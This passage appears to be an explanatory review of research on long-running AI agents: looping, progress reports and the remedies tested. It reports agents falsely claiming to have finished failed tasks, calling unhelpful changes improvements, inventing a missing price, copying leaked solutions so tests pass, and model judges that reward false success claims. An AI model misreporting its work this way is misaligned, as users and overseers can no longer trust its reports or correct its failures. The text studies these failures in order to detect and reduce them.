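Runs with loops also failed more often. With summaries, Qwen3-8B failed in 85% of runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that didn't. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, the figures were 48% and 12%. But a hard task could cause both the loop and the failure.

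Training the agents not to loop gives better evidence about cause and effect. For each repeated call, Chen, Singh and colleagues found the next action in the same run that wasn't a repeat, then trained the model to prefer that action. The share of tasks in which Qwen3-8B looped fell from 57% to 6%, and the average number of steps per task fell from 15 to fewer than 5. Yet its success rate hardly changed, from 25.1% to 25.9%. The success rates of two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each rose by about seven percentage points.

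So repetition was holding back the larger models, but for the smallest one it seems to have been mostly a symptom of being unable to find a useful next step. At 250 points where an agent had looped, Qwen3-8B repeated the old call less often after the training, but it took the action that had originally ended the loop no more often. Instead, it submitted a final answer 24% of the time, up from 4%.

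## Why does fluent output hide the lack of progress?

A premature answer can be harder to notice as a failure than a repeated search, because the agent appears to have finished the task. Qwen3-8B submitted premature answers more often after it was trained to avoid loops.

How fluent a text is doesn't depend on whether the work it describes was done. In the eight-file example, the agent falsely reports completion after converting only three files, but the same report would be accurate and just as well written if it had converted all eight.

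### Why a false report can be as likely as a true one

A model calculates the probability of its next token from its context, not from the files it is working on. Suppose an agent tries to save a file, but the save fails without an error message and leaves the same context as a successful save. The model is then just as likely to report success as if the file had been saved. The state of the task can affect the report only through evidence in the context, such as a failed test, and only if the model uses that evidence.

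Along with the failed tests, the context in the eight-file example contained a plan, several edits and some confident explanations. In ordinary writing, these often come before an announcement that the work is done, so a model trained on such writing may assign a high probability to that announcement. Instruction tuning, which makes a model's text more predictable, helps keep the announcement fluent whether or not it is true.

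How much a report should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often the agent makes it after succeeding than after failing. By Bayes' rule:

P(success | report) / P(failure | report) = [P(success) / P(failure)] × [P(report | success) / P(report | failure)]

Suppose half of an agent's runs succeed, and it reports success after 95% of its successes and 75% of its failures. When it reports success, the probability that the run succeeded is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.75), or about 56%, only six percentage points higher than without the report. If the agent always reported success, the probability would stay at 50%. Similarly, good prose would be a useful sign of success only if the agent wrote worse when it had failed.

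### Comparing reports with the real state of a task

In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang and colleagues compared agents' progress reports with the replayed state of each task in τ²-bench, a public set of customer-service simulations. Agents had to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act but nothing changed yet, something changed but work remaining, or complete.

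The benchmark's own checks determined whether a task was complete. The 20 tasks in which the agent had to transfer the customer to a person counted as complete only after the transfer. Before the first change, either of the two early tags counted as correct, because the environment couldn't show whether the agent had gathered enough information.

Four of the 11 models that ran all the telecom tasks usually left out the tag. The table gives the share of correct reports for four of the others, all made by OpenAI.

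| Model | Before acting | Mid-task | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse mid-task than random guessing among the four tags. In the five models that did worst mid-task, including these two, 82–90% of the wrong tags understated progress by naming a stage before the first change, and the rest marked the task complete too early.

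The models may have misunderstood the tags. A model that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another might tag itself as ready to act, overlooking that the tag was only for agents that hadn't changed anything yet. Runs in which every mid-task report was wrong were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

GPT-6 Astra wrapped all its replies in JSON, a format for structured data, and the program that read the tags rejected every one. The researchers removed the wrapping before calculating the figures in the table, and did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was then right every time mid-task but recognised only about half of the completed tasks. It never reported completion after transferring a customer to a person. On the other tasks, it reported completion only after the customer wrote something like "it works now". It may have been waiting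 for the customer to confirm the fix, which is a sensible standard but not the one in its instructions.

### Missing reports and wrong reports

Wang and colleagues built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support, to control when a report was due, which researchers can't do in a natural conversation. The script supplied everything before each test point, including the assistant's earlier messages, so a mistake at one point couldn't affect the next. At four points in each task, the model had to write a message ending with the right tag. At a fifth, it had to call a tool and leave out the tag.

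In one example, a user wants to move a meeting to Friday and notify the participants. After moving the meeting, the assistant should tell the user that the notification comes next and add the tag for unfinished work. The report is missing if it calls the notification tool immediately or messages the user without a tag, and wrong if it adds the tag for a completed task.

Six of the seven models in the main test reported correctly more often at the end of a task than earlier, by 29 to 89 percentage points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, reported correctly 75% of the time when the task was finished but only 14% of the time after the first step. For GPT-5.5, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

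Most of the failures in StageIF were missing reports, often because the model called a tool instead. Wrong tags made up at most about 14% of the results at any stage. In τ²-bench, by contrast, at least 94% of GPT-4.1's and GPT-5.5's mid-task errors were valid tags that named the wrong stage.

The missing reports in StageIF don't seem to come mainly from confusion about the stage. Stating the true stage in the context closed at most about a sixth of the gap, allowing for uncertainty in the estimate. The models could also produce the right format, since they followed a similar instruction 99% of the time when it applied only to the final message.

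A harness can easily detect a missing tag and ask for it, but a wrong tag looks like a correct one, so the harness has to check the task to find the mistake. In a separate trial where tags helped determine when a run ended, 22.7% of runs stopped because of a missing tag and 1.6% because the model declared completion too early.

### How often failed agents claim success

False completion is more common in other kinds of task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 τ²-bench runs by eight models, of which 1,730 failed. In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer that it has changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

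Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" as claims of success and phrases such as "I'm unable to" as honest reports of failure. By this method, 36% of the failed runs ended with a false claim of success, 44% ended with an honest report of failure, and the rest were unclear. A person who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

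The rate of false completion ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, so reasoning before answering doesn't reliably prevent it. Advani found arguments in Qwen's written reasoning for why an action should have worked, but no check of whether it had.

False completions made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks, compared with 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer could check the phone too. The customer's checks may make false claims less likely, but the tasks differed in other ways. Wang and colleagues' τ²-bench figures come from the telecom tasks, so they may understate how often agents declare completion too early in other kinds of tasks.

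Advani found the same problem in AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated shopping, music and payment apps. Some agents in AppWorld record "success" or "fail" in a database when they stop, so the labels don't depend on the wording of a message. In 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with such a record, the agent had recorded "success". The models, including GPT-4o, were old, so the exact rate is weak evidence about current agents. False reports of success made up a larger share of the failures on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%).

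Many harnesses act on these claims. Wang and colleagues examined 17 frameworks for building agents and found that 13 let a signal from the model determine when to stop. OpenHands, a harness for coding agents, marks a run as finished when the model replies with text and no tool call, although it has a separate label for agents that are stuck. Under that rule, o3-mini's run in *Vending-Bench* would have ended and been marked as finished the first time the model described a tool call instead of making one.

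### When every change is called an improvement

Sometimes the context contains nothing that could show whether a report is true. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit the signup pages of a web app to get more visitors to sign up. After each change, a separate program simulated a fixed group of visitors and counted the signups. The count depended on four features: whether the page had a clear call to action, how large it was, how many steps signing up took and how long the text was. The agent had no access to this program and saw its results only where the evaluator passed them on.

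The agent made six changes in each of nine runs. It called all 54 changes improvements, but 56% of them did not increase signups. Because it reported an improvement every time, its reports gave no information about which changes had worked. Park and Choi call it a *progress mirage* when an evaluator accepts a change that didn't increase signups as progress.

In three of the runs, whether a change was kept depended on the agent's own verdict. One of these runs started with 33 signups and went as follows.

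| Change | Signups afterwards |
|---|---|
| Removed two steps before signup | 47 |
| Rewrote the landing page with a clear call to action | 95 |
| Removed a verification step | 104 |
| Added text about the product's popularity | 98 |
| Put an email field on the landing page | 97 |
| Added a quote from a named customer | 91 |

The last three changes follow common advice for signup pages, and the agent justified them as confidently as the first three. Its own record would show six improvements in a row, but the last three reduced signups by 13.

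Park and Choi compared this arrangement with two others, one in which a stronger model judged each change and one in which an outside evaluator kept a change only if the signup count had gone up. In all three, the software undid rejected changes. The table gives averages over three runs of each arrangement.

| Who judged the changes | Accepted changes that didn't help | Highest signups | Final signups |
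|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 56% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model | 44% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The outside evaluator | 0% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The stronger model had the complete files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the signup count. Its instructions were to reject any change without evidence for it, and included a warning that decorative additions could make the page larger and reduce signups. It still accepted four of the 10 changes that didn't help and rejected three of the eight that helped.

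For example, the model accepted a new banner with a list of benefits, which reduced signups by 23. It also rejected rewrites that would have added 15 and 16 signups, because it had flagged them as breaking some links. It could measure the page's size from the files, but not how much size mattered to these visitors.

In a control task, the judge could check every requirement from the files. The pages needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge accepted every change that helped and rejected the rest. The agent still accepted all its own changes, half of which didn't help. So the judge's errors on the first task came mostly from missing information, while the agent failed to separate helpful changes from unhelpful ones even when it had the information.

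The outside evaluator had a perfect record partly because it followed the same count that the researchers used to score it. It worked almost as well when it reported only whether it had accepted a change, without any numbers. Those runs ended with an average of 110 signups, compared with 113 when the agent also received numbers. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from rejecting bad changes rather than from giving the agent more information.

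This was a small pilot with one agent model and simulated users whose preferences the researchers had chosen, and other preferences would give different error rates. A signup count can also be the wrong goal. In one run, the agent removed a verification step, and the judge objected that this would attract unverified signups. Many website owners would agree, but the study recorded the objection as an error because the count went up.

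After planning the study, Park and Choi also broadened their definition of a mirage to include harmful changes. The original definition counted only accepted changes with exactly zero effect. It would have given a rate of zero in all three arrangements, because every unhelpful change that the agent and the judge accepted had reduced signups. The broader definition makes sense, but adopting it after planning the study makes the result exploratory.

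But the study's basic assumption is realistic. It cites research on online experiments in which about two-thirds of ideas that experts found plausible failed to help. The study also grew out of a real web service, where an agent approved all 57 work cycles it evaluated over about six weeks while visits and signups stayed at zero or flat.

### Models that judge other models' work

Developers often use language models as judges to estimate how often an agent succeeds or to choose training examples. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) tested 12 such judges on 1,302 runs by web agents. Experts had labelled each run after reviewing the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots.

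At least 30% of the runs that each judge marked as successful had failed. Some judges accepted the agent's false claims. In one run, an agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed and then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim in its reasoning and marked the run as a success. In another run, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the basket, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

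The judges also had to assess whether the agent had repeated actions without getting closer to the goal. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini flagged such a loop, it was right 78–93% of the time, depending on the input it received. But it missed at least 41% of the loops.

Advani's results suggest that confident wording misleads models used as judges. He measured how well five of them could tell false completions from real successes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's last message. Giving it the full requirements of the task didn't help.

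The judges did even worse at comparing two failed runs. When one agent had falsely claimed success and another had admitted failure, the judges usually rated the honest agent as more likely to have failed. Training agents with such a judge would reward false claims of success over honest admissions of failure.

A transcript's text does contain some clues. Advani trained a simple program to recognise false completions from the words and word pairs in a run, and it scored 0.83. If people reviewed the 10% of runs that the program ranked most suspicious, they would find 72% of the false completions, compared with 13% using the best judge. But half of the runs in that 10% were real successes. The program's score also fell below 0.7 when it was trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse. So it had mostly learned wording specific to one kind of task, which wouldn't help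 someone reading a transcript of an unfamiliar kind.

The judges in both studies are much less capable than the best models of late 2026, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. But Park and Choi's judge still couldn't have learned how many visitors signed up by reading more carefully.

Checking the result directly can also give the wrong verdict if the rule for success is too narrow. Lù and colleagues found that the benchmarks' own automatic checks recognised only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. One agent correctly named Acadia National Park, but the check failed it for answering in a full sentence.

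### People who check an agent's work

People miss these errors too. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted error but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned participants that these checks covered only the basics.

The participants found and fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

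In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the automatic checks, but in 23 of those they only did something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, would have exposed the error, but testing a cancelled charge would not have.

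In five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the error but didn't realise what the result meant. They averaged almost 11 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and about six on those where they missed it.

The participants fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first three tasks and 51% in the second half, after they had seen their earlier results, but their confidence hardly changed. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which errors the researchers planted.

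A process that looks reasonable can also mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, the agent had to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for a family visiting an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had made up a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one, and only three of those participants noticed.

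In the second study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps seemed reasonable or logical. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they had a flowchart of the steps and 65% when they had a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though the tasks weren't the same.

The third study built such a list into the agent's normal display. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, which could easily be chance in such a small study. But when participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. A clearer account of the work may make people more confident without making them much better at finding errors.

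The experts in *AgentRewardBench* were more consistent. Two of them agreed on 89% of the runs they both labelled. They knew the tasks well, and they could open the website itself when the screenshots weren't enough.

### Mistake or deception?

A false report is a lie only if the model represents the task as unfinished and reports otherwise in order to mislead someone. These studies compare what models report with the state of the task, so they can't establish whether a model lied.

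Many of the errors don't look like deception. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 mostly understated their progress, and GPT-6 Astra failed to report tasks it had completed. When the agent in Park and Choi's study judged its changes, it had no way to detect that signups had fallen.

One of Wang and colleagues' experiments is harder to interpret. They removed the tool needed for the last step and stated that another system was responsible for that step. The share of false completions rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was still unfinished in both cases. The models might have been hiding the missing step, but they might also have concluded that their own part was done. Because Wang and colleagues made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

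Qwen's written reasoning in Advani's study suggests a mistaken belief more than a plan to mislead, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. A better test would be to ask the same model about the task separately, with the same evidence in its context and nothing to gain from claiming success. If it then gave the correct stage, ignorance couldn't explain its false report. It might still have misread the question the first time, so the researchers would also need to test whether it reported differently when it expected someone to check.

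## Which remedies restore progress?

Outcome-based reinforcement learning can discourage false reports. A program can check the files or the database at the end of each attempt, so the model gets no reward for a confident closing message if the work is missing.

Suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. Many training methods compare each attempt with the average of the group:

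advantage = reward − average reward

If two of eight attempts succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, so successful attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and failed ones −0.25. Training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Next-token training on the same eight transcripts would make all of them more likely, including any false announcement of success.

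The drawback is that a single score covers the whole attempt. If an agent makes 300 tool calls and the last one deletes the wrong file, training discourages the 299 good calls as much as the bad one. Good calls appear more often in successful attempts, so this evens out over many attempts, but each one may take hours.

When success is rare, the model learns nothing from most attempts. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) chained school mathematics problems so that each answer fed into the next question. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 83% of single problems but only 3.6% of five-problem chains. If every chain had that success rate, about three-quarters of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, so every advantage in those groups would be zero.

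Training only on five-problem chains brought no improvement. Starting with single problems and gradually lengthening the chains, with the same kind of reward, raised accuracy on five-problem chains, but only to 9.8%.

### Imitation and reinforcement learning on long tasks

Imitation avoids the problem of rare success because the model learns from someone else's completed runs, but it can teach an agent to stop at the wrong time. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained command-line agents on transcripts from a stronger model and varied how much of each transcript they used. Agents tended to stop too early when trained on short openings and to continue too long when trained on long stretches. Those trained on 12,000 tokens per transcript solved more tasks than those trained on 16,000.

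The researchers got better results by training first on short openings, then only on the continuations the model already found most likely. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successful attempts from 110 to 126.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. The model can make more than 300 tool calls per task. On the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, imitation raised its success rate from 43.8% to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 64.0%. The second gain is much larger, but it includes the effect of extra training on 15,000 new tasks.

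The researchers first tried reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete success, but the resulting model never beat the one trained by imitation. They then scored each run by the number of separate checks it passed, and trained a second network, called a *critic*, to predict a run's final score from partway through. A step gets credit if the critic's prediction rises after it, which spreads the reward more sensibly over a long run.

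The two attempts also used different training tasks and starting models, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. Partial credit risks rewarding an agent for passing easy checks without finishing the job. Yang and colleagues removed tasks whose checks were too weak to confirm that the goal had been met.

### Practising with a long history

Developers usually train and test agents with an empty context, but people often give an agent one task after another in the same session. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) had agents work through up to 20 assistant tasks or 40 programming tasks from two existing benchmarks without clearing the conversation or the agent's own files. They did not change the tasks or the grading.

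Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well as when they started each task afresh, while DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 percentage points on average. All three wrote 20–60% fewer tokens per task. Some of this reduction was sensible, because they had already seen the code, but they also reused old mistakes. One agent wrote a script that stopped fetching contacts after 130 records, then reused it in later tasks. Runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 87% for runs whose scripts checked whether they had fetched everything.

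The researchers then trained Muse Glimmer-30B, a model with 30 billion parameters, to work in such sessions. They saved sessions in which the model had produced about 100,000 tokens of history, and had it continue with the next six tasks. The model had failed about three-quarters of the earlier tasks, so it practised with a history full of its own mistakes, which teacher forcing doesn't provide.

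The reward for each task also depended a little on the tasks that followed:

R = 0.85 × (score on this task) + 0.15 × (average score on later tasks)

An agent that left a faulty script behind could therefore lose some of its reward. This part of the reward helped only slightly.

The table shows the results on programming tasks. The agents were trained only on assistant tasks, such as handling email and calendars, so they had to transfer what they learned to programming.

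| Training | Fresh start for each task | One long session |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Single tasks, empty context | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Single tasks, long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row, empty context | 47.6% | 36.9% |
| Six tasks in a row, long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning on single tasks didn't help in a long session. Training with a long history recovered most of the lost accuracy, even when the model did only one task at a time. Adding the sequence of tasks made little difference to accuracy, but the model used 21–41% fewer output tokens across the benchmarks.

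The fully trained model also learned to keep testing its work in long sessions, where the original model mostly stopped. It spent an average of 2.7 turns per programming task on testing, compared with about 1.1 for the original.

This is good evidence that training can reduce the harm from a cluttered history, at least for one model of moderate size. It is weaker evidence about a single long job, because each task could be solved separately, so an agent that failed one could still succeed at the next.

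### A reward against repetition

A higher temperature breaks some loops by adding randomness, but developers can also discourage repetition during training. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for conversations between two characters with private goals. Part of the reward compared each message with the same speaker's previous one:

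non-repetition reward = 1 − overlap

The overlap is a score from 0 to 1, based on how many pairs of neighbouring words the messages share. The researchers scaled down the main reward for each message as the overlap rose, so an exact copy earned nothing.

In two published conversations, the agents Naomi and Donovan plan a team event. In the one from a model trained without the non-repetition reward, they exchanged the same two messages from turn 14 to turn 19, thanking each other and saying they looked forward to the meeting.

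With the non-repetition reward, the wording stayed varied, but the planning still stalled. In turns 7, 11, 16 and 18, the agents promised to send out a poll, but neither reported sending it. Across the test conversations, the average score for achieving the characters' goals was 7.63 out of 10 with the reward and 7.59 without it.

So the reward can remove visible repetition with almost no effect on progress. It also can't detect an idea repeated in new words, or a speaker who alternates between two messages. Similarly, when Chen, Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to stop repeating tool calls, its success rate hardly changed.

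### A short record in place of the history

If an agent repeats a failed action because it has lost track of its work, a clear record may help more than a penalty. Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *PABU*, trained models to work from a short record in place of the full history. It contains:

- the user's request
- the current stage of the task
- the actions already tried in that stage
- the actions now available
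- a few earlier results worth keeping

At each step, the model decides whether to keep the latest result, names the current stage and chooses an action. It moves to a new stage only when it judges the current one complete. In the eight-file example, the record would list the failed rounding fix for as long as the agent worked on billing.

PABU succeeded 81.0% of the time on eight sets of tasks, including household chores and word games in simulated environments. The best earlier method trained on the same collection of transcripts succeeded 65.4% of the time. PABU took 9.5 steps on average, compared with 13.0 for another earlier method.

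Much of this improvement may come from better training examples. Jiang and colleagues identified which actions in successful transcripts were necessary, then trained the model to take the next necessary action wherever the original agent had wasted a step. They tested each change separately on household tasks with a 1-billion-parameter model.

| Actions used in training | What the model saw | Success | Average steps |
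|---|---|---|---|
| All actions from successful runs | Full history | 48.5% | 14.5 |
| Only the necessary actions | Full history | 80.5% | 11.9 |
| Necessary actions in place of wasted ones | Full history | 84.5% | 8.2 |
| Necessary actions in place of wasted ones | Short record | 90.0% | 8.1 |

Better examples accounted for 36 of the 41.5 percentage points gained. The short record added the other 5.5 and halved the text the model had to process.

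PABU did worse than the best earlier method on two sets of tool-use tasks, scoring 35% against 60% on one and 75% against 90% on the other. The tasks were short, so the results don't show whether the record would still contain what the agent needs after hundreds of steps. The model also decides when a stage is complete, so it could move on too early.

### Progress files, fresh contexts and tests

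A harness can keep a similar record without any retraining. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, published in November 2025, describes a way to spread a large programming job over many sessions. AI Engineer (2026) lists the files that the first session creates:

- a list of the features to build, each marked as passing or failing its tests
- a progress file
- a Git repository, which stores earlier versions of the code
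- a script that sets up the program for each new session

Each later session starts with an empty context, reads these files and works on one feature. According to a summary also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the method targets agents that attempt everything at once, declare the project finished because they see some progress, or mark features as complete without testing them properly.

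In the eight-file example, five files would still be marked as failing when the agent said it had finished, so the harness could send the agent back to work. But if the agent can mark a file as passing without running the tests, the list is no more reliable than the agent's claim that it has finished.

This guidance comes from engineering experience, and there is little evidence for the complete method. In a later post about building whole applications, Anthropic describes a harness with three agents: one writes a detailed plan, one builds the program, and one tests it by clicking through it like a user. The builder and the tester agree in advance on what counts as finished. For one part of a program for making video games, they agreed on 27 criteria.

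Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent given the same one-sentence request. The single agent's program looked reasonable, but the games didn't respond to the player's controls. The harness produced a playable game but cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison used only one build of each kind, judged by the developer who designed the harness, so it doesn't show how often the method works or which part of it helped.

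The testing agent also needed a lot of adjustment. In early runs, it found real faults but then reasoned that it should approve the work anyway. Even so, Anthropic found it easier to make a separate tester sceptical than to make the builder criticise its own work.

Some harness methods become unnecessary as models improve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early when it approached what it took to be its context limit, so Anthropic cleared its context between sessions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* gives this as an example of an assumption that can go out of date. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, and Anthropic dropped the resets. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing the work into separate rounds.

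Experiments by Froger and colleagues provide better evidence for fresh contexts. The original Muse Glimmer-30B solved far more programming tasks with fresh starts than in one long session. When the context limit rose from 200,000 tokens to a million, all three commercial models did worse in long sessions, and DeepSeek v4 Pro fell 15.1 percentage points below its result with fresh starts.

These tasks were independent, so an agent needed no context from earlier ones. On a single long job, how well an agent works from a fresh context depends on the notes the last session left.

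Passing tests can also be misleading. In a pilot run that the researchers excluded, a badly configured environment let agents find the official solutions in the hidden history of the code. By the third task, they succeeded every time. Their code passed the tests because it worked, even though they had copied it.

### Voting on every step

Another approach divides the job into steps so small that a model usually gets each one right, then uses voting to catch the remaining errors. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this approach in a system called MAKER, which solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs, a task of 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed at around eight discs in the experiment by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues.

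MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model. For each move, it started new copies of the model and gave them only the strategy, the positions of the discs and the previous move. No copy received a long history, so earlier errors couldn't influence it the way they do in self-conditioning. Each copy answered with the next move and the new positions. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other.

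Suppose a model gets a step right with probability *p*, all its wrong answers are the same, and the votes are independent. If the winning answer needs a lead of *k* votes, it is correct with probability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

The table shows what this means for a model that gets 99% of single steps right.

| Lead needed | Errors per step after voting | Chance of a perfect 20-disc solution |
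|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each vote added to the required lead makes errors about a hundred times rarer, so a task a hundred times as long needs a lead only about one vote larger. GPT-4.1 mini made fewer errors than the model in the table, so a lead of three votes was enough for it.

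The cost stays low only if each step is small. If each copy had to write 1,000 moves at once with 99% accuracy per move, two copies would almost never produce the same correct sequence. By the paper's formula, the whole job would cost more than 10,000 times as much.

MAKER also threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote more than about 700 tokens for a single move, its error rate rose from roughly one in a thousand to about one in ten. These long answers often repeated the same reasoning. Throwing them away mattered most on the few moves where several copies were likely to make the same mistake, including one that needed 18 rounds of voting.

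Voting only helps if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. If a model gets a step right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a lead of three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%. In the eight-file example, most copies might propose the same bad rounding fix, and voting would then make that fix more likely to be chosen.

The method also needs someone to work out the steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy for the puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out. An agent with tools could have done the same by writing a short program. The experiment shows that errors don't have to build up over a million model calls, but it didn't test whether a model can divide a real project into steps like these.

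A model could make the plan itself, but *Procedural Memory for Language Agents* (Leung, Shen and Ye, 2026) points out that the plan may then contain the model's usual mistakes about the order of steps. The paper recommends treating such a plan as a hypothesis and checking it against what happens when the agent follows it.

### When no test defines success

On jobs with no test, such as writing an essay or a business plan, the remedies need some substitute.

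| Remedy | Possible substitute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based reinforcement learning | A score from a person or another model | The model may learn to please the judge |
| PABU | Example runs that someone considers successful | People may disagree about which actions were necessary |
| Feature list and tests | Written criteria | The agent may meet the criteria and still do poor work |
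| MAKER | A judge that decides which answers mean the same | Two good answers may have nothing in common |

The non-repetition reward works without a test, but it only measures whether the words are new.

Reinforcement learning can still bring gains when another model does the scoring. In the hardest conversations that Wang, Chong and colleagues tested, imitation raised the average goal score from 5.91 to 7.11 out of 10, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 7.65. Imitation contributed more than twice as much as reinforcement learning, whereas Yang and colleagues found the reverse on command-line tasks. The studies differ in too many ways to show that the type of reward caused the difference.

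Tiny changes to a conversation, such as adding a space, could make the judge's scores for the same reply vary with a standard deviation of up to about 0.8 points. Because the scores were this unreliable, the researchers used the goal score only when the model's alternative replies received clearly different scores. Otherwise, they rewarded the reply for following the model's stated strategy. GPT-4o judged the final results, so the gains are improvements in another model's ratings.

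Anthropic tried written criteria for website design, a task where agents tended to praise their own mediocre work. A separate agent opened each design in a browser, scored it for overall quality, originality, technical execution and ease of use, and wrote a critique. The agent that made the design then revised it, usually over 5 to 15 rounds.

The scores rose and then levelled off, but the developer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. A phrase in the criteria saying that the best designs were "museum quality" also made the designs look more alike. An agent's score can keep improving after the work has stopped getting better, so it makes sense to save the earlier versions and have a person choose between them.
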